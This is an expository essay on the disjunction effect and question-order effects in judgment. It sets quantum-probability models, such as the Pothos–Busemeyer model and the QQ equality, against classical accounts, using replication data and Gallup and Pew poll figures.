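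In another problem, students could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii after a hard exam. More than half bought it if they had passed, and more than half if they had failed. When the result was due a day after the offer expired, only 32 per cent bought it, and 61 per cent paid \$5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment comes from *Thinking through uncertainty*, which Shafir and Tversky also published in 1992. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Eighty participants played a series of these games on a computer for real payoffs, each time against a different stranger and without feedback. In some games, they learned the other player's move before choosing.

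| Choice | First outcome known | Second outcome known | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play again, same 98 students | 69% (won) | 59% (lost) | 36% |
| Play again, separate groups | 69% (won) | 57% (lost) | 38% |
| Buy the holiday | 54% (passed) | 57% (failed) | 32% |
| Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 97% (other defected) | 84% (other cooperated) | 63% |

Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people look for a reason to act. A winner can afford to lose the second bet, and a loser has a chance to get out of the red. Someone who doesn't know the result has no definite reason to play. To test this, the experimenters added \$400 to both results of the first game, so that everyone won either \$600 or \$300. Everyone then had the same reason to play, which was that they would stay ahead. The drop disappeared, and 75 per cent played after winning \$600, 69 per cent after winning \$300,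 and 73 per cent when they didn't know.

Tversky and Shafir also used prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a starting point. Suppose that a gain of $x$ dollars is worth $\sqrt{x}$ and a loss of $x$ dollars is worth $-2\sqrt{x}$. After a win, playing again is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{400}+\tfrac12\sqrt{100} = 15$, compared with $\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$ for stopping. After a loss, playing is worth about −9.1 and stopping −20, so people play again in both cases. If people who don't know the result ignore the first game, playing is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{200}-\sqrt{100}\approx -2.9$ and stopping is worth zero, so they stop. They break the sure-thing principle even though all the probabilities are an ordinary one half, because they measure the bet from a different starting point when they don't know the result.

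### The replication record

The disjunction effect has replicated better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the gamble. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) lists three replications of the Prisoner's Dilemma result. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2024) argues that one of them, by Rachel Croson, is a different test because her participants guessed the other player's move instead of being told it.

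In 2001, Anton Kühberger and colleagues found no significant disjunction effect for the gamble with the original stakes, lower stakes or real money. In the real-money version, students risked their own money and found out only at the end that they would not have to pay. A close online replication with 890 participants later reproduced the holiday result but found at most a weak effect for the gamble.

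*The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) is the largest study of the gamble. Its main experiment had 1,119 online participants, of whom 822 passed the attention checks. Everyone answered the known and unknown versions at five different imaginary stakes, from winning \$50 or losing \$25 to winning \$400 or losing \$200. About half began with the block of known outcomes and the rest with the unknown ones.

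Broekaert and colleagues also tabulate how often people gave each combination of answers in earlier studies, so we can work out the overall rates. The last column is the share of people who played after a win and after a loss but not when they didn't know the outcome.

| Experiment (same people in all conditions) | Won | Lost | Unknown | Played only when they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, 98 people | 69% | 59% | 36% | 27% |
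| Kühberger and colleagues, 35 people | 80% | 38% | 43% | 9% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 55 people | 64% | 47% | 39% | 16% |
| Broekaert, pilot, 94 people | 45% | 66% | 60% | 5% |
| Broekaert, known first, 407 people | 60% | 73% | 67% | 8% |
| Broekaert, unknown first, 415 people | 58% | 65% | 70% | 7% |

The rows for Broekaert and colleagues use the original stakes. When the unknown block came first, their participants played more often without knowing the result than in either known case. Apart from the original study, only the one by Charles Lambdin and Charles Burdsal has an unknown rate below both known rates, and the gap there is eight points, compared with 23 in the original.

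Both deviations came mainly from the 429 participants who had turned down at least one single gamble. In this group, those who saw the unknown block first played significantly more often in it than in the known cases (p = 0.0002 or lower). Those who saw the known block first played less often in the unknown case, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.062 with a correction for ties). The remaining 393 participants, who had accepted all the single gambles, showed neither effect clearly.

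People's choices in the second block may be partly a reaction to the first, so a comparison of the first blocks alone is useful. People who began with known outcomes played 60 per cent of the time after a win and 73 per cent after a loss, while those who began with the unknown outcome played 70 per cent of the time. At the original stakes, the unknown rate is therefore between the two known rates when people have not seen the other versions.

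### Pothos and Busemeyer's model

Pothos and Busemeyer's quantum account of the Prisoner's Dilemma represents a player with four amplitudes, one for each combination of a belief about the other player and an intended action. We can write them in the order DD, DC, CD, CC, where the first letter is the other player's expected move and the second is the player's own intended move.

**The starting state.** An undecided player has four equal amplitudes, $\psi = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$.

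If the experimenter says that the other player defected, the model keeps the first two amplitudes, sets the other two to zero, and rescales the state to $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0,0)$. If the experimenter says that the other player cooperated, the state becomes $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,0,1,1)$. Both updates follow Lüders' rule, applied here to being told something instead of answering a question. If the player is told nothing, the state doesn't change.

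**Payoffs.** The state then rotates towards the more profitable action. In their example, defecting earns 10 instead of 5 against a defector, and 25 instead of 20 against a cooperator. The advantage is 5 either way, so one parameter $\mu$ describes the pull towards defection under both beliefs. For each belief, the matrix that drives the rotation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}\begin{pmatrix}\mu&1\\1&-\mu\end{pmatrix}.$$

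After a time of $\pi/2$, the probability of defecting is $\tfrac12+\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is 90 per cent for $\mu = 0.51$. The probability is the same in the unknown case because this rotation, like the payoff part of the four-dimensional face model, produces no interference.

**Cognitive dissonance.** Pothos and Busemeyer then add a dissonance term, as in the face model. Someone who intends to cooperate comes to expect cooperation. The matrix for this, with strength $\gamma$, is

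$$-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\\1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On its own, with $\gamma = 1$, it turns the undecided state into one where the player either expects defection and defects or expects cooperation and cooperates, each with probability 1/2.

The sum of the two matrices acts until time $\pi/2$. The probability of defecting is then the sum of the squared magnitudes of the DD and CD amplitudes. *A Generalized Quantum-Inspired Decision Making Model for Intelligent Agent* runs a model of this form with $\mu = 0.51$ and $\gamma = 2.09$. With these values, the player defects with probability 0.81 after learning that the opponent defected, 0.65 after learning that the opponent cooperated, and 0.57 without knowing the opponent's choice. The two known cases average 0.73, so the interference term is $0.57 - 0.73 = -0.16$.

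Pothos and Busemeyer compare this with a Markov model that has the same four combinations and its own dissonance term, but uses probabilities instead of amplitudes. The uninformed player's starting probabilities, $\tfrac14(1,1,1,1)$, are the average of those for the two informed players. A Markov process turns an average of starting points into the average of the results, so the unknown rate must be the average of the known rates, however strong the dissonance.

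Broekaert and colleagues extended the Markov and quantum models to the gamble and added a simpler logistic model, in which the chance of playing depends on a weighted utility. For each group of participants, cautious and less cautious, they fitted each model's nine parameters to 30 rates. Their measure of misfit, $G$, is zero for a perfect fit. Summed over both groups, it was 123.2 for the logistic model, 120.9 for the Markov model and 47.0 for the quantum model. Each group had 21 more rates than parameters, so a correct model would have a $G$ of about 21 per group if all answers were independent. The quantum model had 23 and 24, so it fitted about as well as sampling error allows.

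The classical models lost because they cannot put the unknown rate outside the range of the two known rates. But this restriction comes from an assumption in both models, that someone who doesn't know the result can be described as a weighted mixture of someone who expects a win and someone who expects a loss. The comparison did not include a classical model without that assumption.

The size of the interference also varied. *Brainwave Phase Stability* describes a finding that the interference phase is the same, 107 ± 7 degrees, in all two-stage gamble experiments, which would remove the need to fit it. Fitting the original acceptance rates requires about 116 degrees, and fitting those of Broekaert and colleagues' unknown-first group requires about 82 degrees. Any angle above 90 degrees puts the unknown rate below the average of the two known rates, but in that group the unknown rate was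 above both.

### Being told is not conditioning

*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* presents both 1992 experiments as violations of the sure-thing principle and therefore of classical probability. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reject that inference. In the law of total probability, $P(G|W)$ is the probability that someone plays again ($G$) given that they won the first bet ($W$). The event $W$ is the coin landing a certain way, whether or not anyone tells the player.

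If the experimenter says nothing, the coin can't influence the decision, so $P(G|W)$ equals $P(G)$. If the experimenter reveals the result, $P(G|W)$ can be quite different. There are therefore two probability distributions, $P_u$ for unrevealed outcomes and $P_r$ for revealed ones, and the law holds in each:

$$P_u(G) = P(W)P_u(G|W)+P(L)P_u(G|L),$$
$$P_r(G) = P(W)P_r(G|W)+P(L)P_r(G|L).$$

In the experiments, $P_u(G)$ is smaller than both $P_r(G|W)$ and $P_r(G|L)$. The axioms of probability don't relate these numbers, because they come from different distributions.

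Gelastopoulos and Le Mens give the example of a population in which half would play again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. So 50 per cent play after a known win, 50 per cent after a known loss, and none when the result is unknown. Yet nobody breaks the sure-thing principle, because nobody would play in both known cases.

People can also violate the principle without producing a disjunction effect in the overall rates. Suppose half of them play whenever they know the result and refuse when they don't, while the other half do the opposite. Everyone violates the principle, but all three rates are 50 per cent. So the overall rates alone don't establish whether any individual violates the principle.

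This objection removes the argument that the data contradict the law of total probability. Quantum models remain possible, but they too must treat being told an outcome as conditioning on it. Pothos and Busemeyer do this by applying Lüders' rule to the experimenter's announcement. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that the objection does not cover experiments in which people guess an outcome instead of learning it.

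### The disjunction law

Overall rates can still reveal violations of the sure-thing principle if they are extreme enough. Let $x_A$ be the share of people who would take an action if they knew that event A had occurred, $x_{\text{not}A}$ the share if they knew it hadn't, and $x_U$ the share if they didn't know.

Suppose the known rates are 90 and 80 per cent. At most 10 per cent refuse in one case and at most 20 per cent in the other, so at least 70 per cent would act in both. By the sure-thing principle, all of them must also act when they don't know. In general, $x_U \ge x_A + x_{\text{not}A} - 1$. The principle applies equally to refusing, which gives $1-x_U \ge (1-x_A)+(1-x_{\text{not}A})-1$. Together, these make up what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

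$$x_A + x_{\text{not}A} - 1 \;\le\; x_U \;\le\; x_A + x_{\text{not}A}.$$

They also prove that no stricter test is possible with these three rates, because any rates that satisfy the law could come from a population in which no one breaks the principle.

For the gamble with separate groups, the lower limit is $0.69+0.57-1 = 0.26$, and the observed rate was 0.38. These rates could come from a population in which 38 per cent always play, 31 per cent play only after a win, 19 per cent play only after a loss and 12 per cent never play. The data therefore can't show that anyone violated the principle.

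Of the 98 students who answered all three versions, 26 played in both known cases but not in the unknown one, and four did the opposite, so 30 gave answers that break the principle. Broekaert and colleagues object that a single answer is partly a matter of chance, so a pattern of three answers need not express three firm preferences. The data support this objection. If every student had answered each version independently with the overall probabilities, the share playing in both known cases but not in the unknown one would have been $0.69\times0.59\times0.64 = 0.26$, and the observed share was 0.27. All eight combinations of answers match the shares predicted this way to within about one percentage point.

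This also makes it unlikely that the students were a two-type population. Stable types would make people who play after a win less likely to play after a loss, but the students' answers to the two versions were unrelated. But chance doesn't explain why the students became less willing to play when they didn't know the result.

The evidence from the holiday problem is ambiguous. Shafir and colleagues asked another 123 students what they would choose after each exam result, and two thirds made the same choice both times. They conclude that many of the 61 per cent who paid to wait were buying information that wouldn't change their decision. But about 30 per cent also paid to wait when they already knew the result. Together with the third whose choice did depend on the result, they make up as much as 63 per cent, so the 61 per cent could be explained without anyone having paid for useless information.

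The Prisoner's Dilemma rates do break the law. When players don't know the other player's move, the lower limit for defection is $0.97+0.84-1 = 0.81$, but the observed rate was 0.63. Equivalently, at most $3+16 = 19$ per cent can cooperate, but 37 per cent did. If the choices expressed preferences, at least 18 per cent of them violated the principle. The gap is roughly two and a half standard errors, even if we treat the rates as coming from three independent samples of only 80 choices each.

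This is still not a violation of classical probability. Savage's principle assumes that the event doesn't depend on the choice, but players may think it does. Suppose a player believes that people like her tend to make the same move as she does. Let $a$ be the probability she assigns to the other player cooperating if she cooperates, and $b$ the probability if she defects. With Pothos and Busemeyer's payoffs, she expects to earn $5+15a$ by cooperating and $10+15b$ by defecting, so cooperating looks better whenever $a-b$ is more than one third. Once she knows the other player's move, her own choice no longer changes its probability, and defecting always earns more.

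### The same limits on interference

Quantum models don't help explain these rates either. When being told an outcome projects the state, the limits on interference derived earlier apply. With two known cases, these limits, which come from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, are the same as those the disjunction law gets by counting people. They also hold for a mixed population, because averaging over people preserves an inequality of this form.

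Pothos and Busemeyer's model is subject to them, since telling the player a move projects the state and a single rotation follows in all three conditions. Its limit is even a little stricter, because the undecided player gives both moves equal weight. Cooperation in the unknown case can't exceed

$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{0.03}+\sqrt{0.16}\big)^2 \approx 0.16,$$

so defection can't fall below 84 per cent if the model matches the original known rates. No choice of $\mu$, $\gamma$ or decision time changes this.

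The model looks successful because it was fitted to the average over several experiments. The original study and the three replications that Pothos and Busemeyer list have average defection rates of about 84, 66 and 55 per cent, close to the model's 81, 65 and 57. For these averages, the same formula gives a lower limit for defection of about 52 per cent, just below the 55 per cent observed when the opponent's choice is unknown. The model can therefore fit the average even though the best-known single experiment in the set rules it out.

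The limits also imply that projective models can violate the sure-thing principle only for people whose choices stay uncertain even when they know the outcome. If a player would certainly defect after hearing either of the other player's moves, neither projected state has any part that leads to cooperation. Their sum then has none either, so the player must also defect without news.

A modeller can avoid the limits by dropping the projection. In Broekaert and colleagues' model, someone who reads that they won keeps some amplitude for having lost, because the surrounding gambles blur the information. The states for winning and losing then need not be at right angles, as they are in Cheon and Takahashi's model. But dropping the projection removes the prediction that made the projective version testable.

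### Players with graded expectations

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's objection concerns what the other player actually did, but quantum modellers often mean what the participant expects the other player to do. Nasu and Maruyama (2026) examine this second reading in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*. Under this reading, the law of total probability does constrain the data. If every participant expects either defection or cooperation, the overall defection rate is an average over the two groups.

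To get a contradiction, however, we must also assume that someone who merely expects defection behaves like someone who knows about it. Every uninformed player would then be certain of the other's move. Nasu and Maruyama drop this assumption. Their model gives each participant a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they expect defection, then groups participants by ranges of that number. Participants at the two extremes defect at the same rates as informed players, while those in the middle have a separate rate, which the experiment did not measure.

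Their first theorem states that three ranges suffice to reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. The proof puts a small share $t$ of participants at each extreme and solves for the rate in the middle:

$$q = \frac{d_U - t(d_D+d_C)}{1-2t},$$

where $d_D$ and $d_C$ are the known rates and $d_U$ is the unknown one. If $t$ is small enough, $q$ is a proper probability. For the original Prisoner's Dilemma, let 10 per cent be sure of defection and 10 per cent sure of cooperation. The other 80 per cent then have to defect with probability $(0.63-0.181)/0.8\approx 0.56$, and the overall rate is $0.097+0.084+0.449 = 0.63$.

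A second theorem follows from the first. If the quantum model produces three rates, none of them exactly 0 or 1, some version of the classical model produces them too. Nasu and Maruyama conclude that the classical model is no less expressive than the quantum one. For these rates it is more expressive, because their quantum model is projective and can't give 97, 84 and 63 per cent. They write that the unknown rate can fall below both known rates if the interference term is negative enough. That is true in general, but the term can't be negative enough here.

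Their third theorem compares how the models represent undecided players. The conventional classical model has none, and in the new classical model only the people in the middle ranges are undecided. In the quantum model nearly every state is undecided, because a state picked at random has zero probability of lying exactly in the subspace for one expectation.

The classical model fits easily because its middle rate is a free parameter, and it doesn't explain why undecided players cooperate 44 per cent of the time when informed players do so 3 or 16 per cent of the time. It satisfies the law of total probability but violates the sure-thing principle, as any model of these rates must if each choice expresses a preference. Experimenters could test the model by asking players how likely they think their opponent is to defect, then comparing how often players defect at each level of belief. But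 asking might itself change the choice, as it seemed to in the face experiment.

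## Do question-order effects need a quantum model?

Pollsters have long known that an earlier question can change the answers to a later one. Order also matters outside polls. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, medical professionals judge the probability of a disease differently when they receive the same two pieces of evidence in reverse order, and people rate Korea as more similar to China than China is to Korea. Quantum models can produce such effects whenever two questions are incompatible. For pairs of yes-or-no questions, they also make a prediction with no parameters to fit, which avoids the objection that modellers choose their interference terms after seeing the data.

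### The Clinton–Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. For Clinton, 50 per cent said yes when his question came first and 57 per cent when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68 per cent and 60 per cent. The gap between the two men was 18 points when comparing answers to the first question and 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

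Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, left out the people who answered neither yes nor no, which raises all the rates a little. The shares of the remaining 879 people were:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 |

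The poll also shows an interference effect, because Gore's rate drops from 0.76 to 0.67 when the Clinton question comes first. The first question can be treated as if it were asked alone, provided that respondents don't know another is coming. That assumption failed in the face experiment but is more plausible in a poll.

A Bayesian model can't reproduce these figures. Since answering does not change a respondent's state $s$ in such a model, the probability of two yeses is

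$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{yes to Clinton}|s)\,P(\text{yes to Gore}|s).$$

Reversing the questions only swaps the last two factors. A modeller could give the two halves of the sample different distributions over $s$, but Wang and Busemeyer object that this only redescribes the results and rules nothing out.

In a projective model, let $A$ and $B$ be the projectors for "yes" to Clinton and "yes" to Gore. The probability of two yeses is $\|BA\psi\|^2$ with Clinton first and $\|AB\psi\|^2$ with Gore first, and these can differ if $A$ and $B$ don't commute. Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this in a plane where the two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart. They choose the state so that the probability of a yes is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each comes first. After either answer to one question, the probability of a yes to the other is 1/2. The probability of two yeses is therefore $0.70\times0.5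 = 0.35$ with Clinton first and $0.96\times0.5 = 0.48$ with Gore first.

The plane is only an illustration. In the real poll, 92 per cent of those who said yes to Clinton then said yes to Gore, while 74 per cent of those who said yes to Gore then said yes to Clinton. If each answer were a line, as in the plane, reciprocity would make these rates equal, so a quantum model of the poll has to represent the answers as larger subspaces.

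### The QQ equality

The prediction is that matching answers (two yeses or two noes) are equally common in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". To prove it, write $\bar A = I - A$ and $\bar B = I - B$ for the two "no" answers. With A first, two yeses have probability $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho ABA)$ and two noes have probability $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho\bar A\bar B\bar A)$. Multiplying out the second operator gives

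$$\bar A\bar B\bar A = I - A - B + AB + BA - ABA.$$

When we add $ABA$, the last term cancels:

$$ABA + \bar A\bar B\bar A = I - A - B + AB + BA = I - (A-B)^2.$$

The right side stays the same if we exchange $A$ and $B$, which proves the equality. The proof works for every state, pure or mixed, and in any number of dimensions. It therefore also covers a sample of people in different states, as long as both halves have the same mix of states.

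An order effect can still occur, but any rise in the share of people who answer yes to both questions must come with an equal fall in the share who answer no to both. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the share of double yeses is 0.073 higher with Gore first, and the share of double noes is 0.076 lower. Wang and Busemeyer's test statistic, $q_{QQ}$, is the share of non-matching answers with A first minus the share with B first. Here it is $0.221 - 0.225 \approx -0.003$.

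Each table has four frequencies that add up to 1, so the two tables together contain six independent numbers. The equality is a single equation relating the tables, so it leaves five of those numbers free. Reciprocity is stricter, and *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) presents data that satisfy the equality but not the equations that reciprocity imposes.

The derivation assumes that nothing except the first answer changes the respondent's state between the questions.

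### The test on national surveys

Wang and Busemeyer began with four Gallup polls, chosen because they show four different kinds of order effect, and two laboratory experiments of their own. The table gives the share of yes answers to each question when it came first and when it came second.

| Questions | Yes to A, first → second | Yes to B, first → second | $q_{QQ}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore honest | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | −0.003 |
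| Newt Gingrich / Bob Dole honest | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | −0.003 |
| Many whites dislike blacks / many blacks dislike whites | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | −0.019 |
| Pete Rose / Joe Jackson eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | +0.151 |
| Racial hostility, laboratory | 31% → 54% | 39% → 54% | +0.076 |
| Affirmative action for minorities / for women, laboratory | 53% → 59% | 70% → 64% | +0.043 |

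Only the baseball poll has a $q_{QQ}$ significantly different from zero, by more than five standard errors. The laboratory results are weak support, because each experiment had 224 usable participants and $q_{QQ}$ had a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06.

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each, again adding two laboratory experiments. The news service Inside Science reports that the surveys were the Clinton–Gore poll, three other Gallup polls and 66 Pew Research Center polls from 2001 to 2011, and that the equality held every time the two questions were asked back to back.

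A single survey can't test the equality very precisely. If 30 per cent of people give non-matching answers, a survey of 651 people would usually miss a $q_{QQ}$ of 0.05, and even one of 3,006 would often miss 0.03. The evidence comes from the surveys taken together. When Wang and colleagues plotted the change in double yeses against the change in double noes, the points lay around the predicted line, which has a slope of −1. Sampling error would produce part of that slope even without an order effect, because a sample with too many double yeses tends to have too few double noes. If each makes up 40 per cent of the answers, sampling error alone gives the two changes a correlation of −0.67.

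The equality assumes that respondents learn nothing new between the two questions, and Wang and Busemeyer explain the baseball exception by a failure of this assumption. Before each question, Gallup told respondents why the player was ineligible. Rose had faced charges of betting on baseball, and Jackson of taking money to fix the 1919 World Series. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that this background could be written into the questions themselves. Gallup would then be asking two longer questions with nothing between them, and the equality should hold. Since almost every question tells the respondent something, the explanation needs a rule for when information belongs to a question and when it comes between two questions.

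### Yukalov and Sornette's objections

Yukalov and Sornette tested their conditions on these polls and concluded that explaining the results does not require quantum theory. They point out that the equality holds trivially for classical joint probabilities. If every combination of answers, such as "yes to Clinton and no to Gore", has the same probability in both orders, the totals must also agree.

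This is correct but applies only when there is no order effect. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the frequencies of the individual answer combinations change with question order, so classical symmetry can't explain why the totals agree. Surveys in which the order made no difference satisfy the equality without supporting any model, so it is informative only when there is an order effect. Yukalov and Sornette accept that the asymmetry is the real puzzle. They say that a quantum explanation would have to calculate the individual probabilities and match them to the observed frequencies, which the equality doesn't do.

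They also consider the poll figures too unstable to be strong evidence. On 3 October 1997, 56 per cent of respondents called Clinton honest and 47 per cent Gore. By 30 October the figures were 62 and 53 per cent. Clinton led Gore both times, the reverse of the September result. But Gallup compared two halves of one sample at the same time, so drift from month to month affects both halves equally. The equality also holds for every state, so it should still hold if public opinion changes.

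Their remaining objection is that poll answers are not entangled events, because nothing stays unresolved once a respondent has answered. But the two questions commute in their theory, so it predicts no order effect like the one in the poll unless something else changes the respondent's state.

Yukalov later allowed for such a change. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* lists question-order bias among the "dynamic inconsistencies", or shifts in preference over time, that the theory can explain. Its example is a December 2008 poll in which 88 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked just after a question about George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78 per cent without that question.

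Wang and Busemeyer disagree with Yukalov and Sornette about what respondents have in mind before they are asked. Wang and Busemeyer think people often construct an opinion when asked, especially on unfamiliar combinations of topics, and that people with more experience can answer both questions from one compatible representation. The Clinton–Gore frequencies can't settle this, because people who had already made up their minds can also produce them.

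### Classical explanations of the equality

Suppose that everyone has an opinion of both politicians before the interview, but some people repeat their first answer to the second question, perhaps to seem consistent. Let 47 per cent think both men honest, 20 per cent neither, 28 per cent only Gore and 5 per cent only Clinton. Let a third of the people in the last two groups be repeaters. A repeater who trusts only Gore says no twice if the interviewer starts with Clinton, and yes twice if the interviewer starts with Gore. The model gives these shares:

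| Answers | Clinton first: model | Poll | Gore first: model | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.187 | 0.177 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.217 | 0.213 |

A model with four adjustable parameters reproduces the poll results to within about 0.012 without superposition. The equality holds exactly in this model because repeaters give the same answer to both questions, whichever comes first, and everyone else's answers don't depend on the order.

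The same idea works for other patterns. In the poll on racial hostility, both rates rose by 10 to 12 points when the question came second. This would happen if about 11 per cent of respondents said no to whichever question came first and yes to the other. Their two answers differ in either order, so the equality still holds. In general, it holds whenever the people who give matching answers in one order would also do so in the other.

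After Wang and colleagues challenged critics to find a suitable classical account, David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder developed models of this kind. Their paper, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* (2018), discusses a class of "repeat-choice" models. Kang's *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) proves that repetition at a fixed rate satisfies the QQ equality whatever the initial opinions are, and that mixing different types of people preserves it if the mix is the same in both question orders.

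Wang and colleagues had already tested and rejected a repeat-choice model. Kang reports that a version satisfying the equality predicts order effects proportional to the difference between the two initial rates, but in the surveys the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A single fixed tendency to repeat answers therefore can't explain all the surveys. A classical modeller has to assume different tendencies for different topics, much as a quantum modeller has to choose a different state and different projectors.

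The two approaches still differ in one respect. Every projective model must satisfy the equality, while a classical model satisfies it only if the habits have the right symmetry. If people are more likely to repeat a no than a yes, the equality fails by

$$q_{QQ} = (r_{no}-r_{yes})(p_A - p_B),$$

where the $r$'s are the rates of repetition and the $p$'s are the shares of yeses when each question comes first. In the Clinton–Gore example, a difference of 20 percentage points between the two rates of repetition would give a $q_{QQ}$ of about −0.046. That is less than two standard errors in a poll of this size. To find such an asymmetry, an analyst would have to check whether $q_{QQ}$ rises or falls with $p_A - p_B$ across many surveys.

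Costello and Watts give a different classical account in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (2018). In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with a small probability $d$, so their average estimate for an event with probability $p$ is $(1-2d)p + d$. Costello and Watts say the model also explains the QQ equality when they add priming, in which the first question influences the second.

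Costello and Watts argue that their noise model explains two further regularities that the quantum model can't. The first is that people's estimates of the four probabilities in $P(A) + P(B) - P(A\text{ and }B) - P(A\text{ or }B)$ combine to about zero, with observed averages between −0.07 and 0.03. The noise model predicts zero because the four errors of $d$ cancel. The second is that estimates for $P(A\text{ and }B) + P(A\text{ and not }B) - P(A)$ combine to a positive number. In the noise model one error of $d$ is left over, and the observed averages were between 0.25 and 0.38. Exchanging $A$ and $B$ gave similar values. In a projective model, the second expression is zero if people consider $A$ first, so the model can't make both it and the exchanged version positive. But these are numerical estimates of things like tomorrow's weather, and a quantum model of yes-or-no answers need not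 describe those.

Kang also tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, using 18 pairs of questions. It held to within 0.02 for 5 pairs and failed for 13. However, for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99 per cent in most measurements, so its answers varied too little to compare with a survey. Swapping the labels of the two options changed whether the equality held for 4 of the 13 pairs on which Kang tried the swap. Kang concludes that such a test can't identify how the model reaches its answers until the model's probabilities are shown to vary enough.

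### Asking the first question again

Suppose an interviewer asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) expect that, for a large class of questions, people will repeat their first answer whatever they said in between. They call this response replicability, and show that projective models can't produce both it and an order effect.

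The proof takes a few lines. Splitting $\psi$ into $A\psi + \bar A\psi$ gives

$$BA\psi - AB\psi = \bar A B A\psi - A B\bar A\psi.$$

The squared length of $\bar A B A\psi$ is the probability of saying yes to A, yes to B and then no to A. The squared length of $AB\bar A\psi$ is the probability of saying no to A, yes to B and then yes to A. If everyone repeats their first answer to A, both probabilities are zero, and so $BA\psi = AB\psi$. The squared lengths of $BA\psi$ and $AB\psi$ are the probabilities of saying yes to both questions in the two orders, so these probabilities are equal. The same argument with $\bar A$ or $\bar B$ covers the other combinations of answers, so there is no order effect.

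POVMs don't help if the state changes by the usual extension of Lüders' rule, which multiplies the state by $\sqrt E$ for an answer with effect $E$. If $E$ is the effect for yes, the probability of answering yes and then no to the same question is $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho E(I-E))$. If this is zero in every state, then $E^2 = E$, so $E$ is a projector and the earlier proof applies.

The conflict is a matter of degree when some people do change their answers. The two arrows on the right side of the identity are at right angles, and a change of mind about A is equally likely after a yes and after a no to B. The total probability $c$ of changing one's answer to A therefore satisfies

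$$c \ge 2\Big(\sqrt{P(A \text{ then } B)} - \sqrt{P(B \text{ then } A)}\Big)^2$$

for each combination of answers. For Clinton and Gore, the double noes give the strictest limit, and only about 1 per cent of people need to change their answer about Clinton. For the racial hostility poll, the limit is about 11 per cent. An experiment that found fewer changes than that on the same questions would refute the projective account of that poll. In Wang and Busemeyer's plane, half of all respondents would change their answer.

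Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 participants questions in the sequence A, B, A on 12 sets of issues that had previously shown order effects. They report that the results support the quantum prediction that the second answer to A becomes uncertain when an incompatible question comes in between. This removes the objection for those issues, but it doesn't single out the quantum model, because people can also change their minds about Clinton when thinking about Gore reminds them of something.

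### Quantum instruments

Even where people do change some answers, a projective model has trouble representing their memory of earlier ones. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, point out that in such a model, answering an incompatible question interferes with the record of the previous answer. But respondents can usually remember what they said a minute ago. The paper recommends quantum instruments, which Davies and Lewis introduced in physics. An instrument assigns to each answer $x$ a map $\mathcal I_x$ on density operators. The probability of the answer is $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_x\rho)$, and the new state is $\mathcal I_x\rho$ divided by that probability. Lüders' rule is the special case $\mathcal I_x\rho = P_x\rho P_x$, and other instruments can change the state differently.

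Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, constructed instruments that combine order effects with response replicability. They later added the QQ equality, according to *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023). In a simple example with all three properties, the respondent has a state of opinion and a notebook with one blank line for each question. If the line for a question is blank, the respondent answers by a projective measurement of the opinion and writes the answer down; otherwise, they read out what is written. In the sequence A, B, A, the third answer therefore always repeats the first. The first two answers come from ordinary projections, so they can show an order effect and must satisfy the QQ equality.

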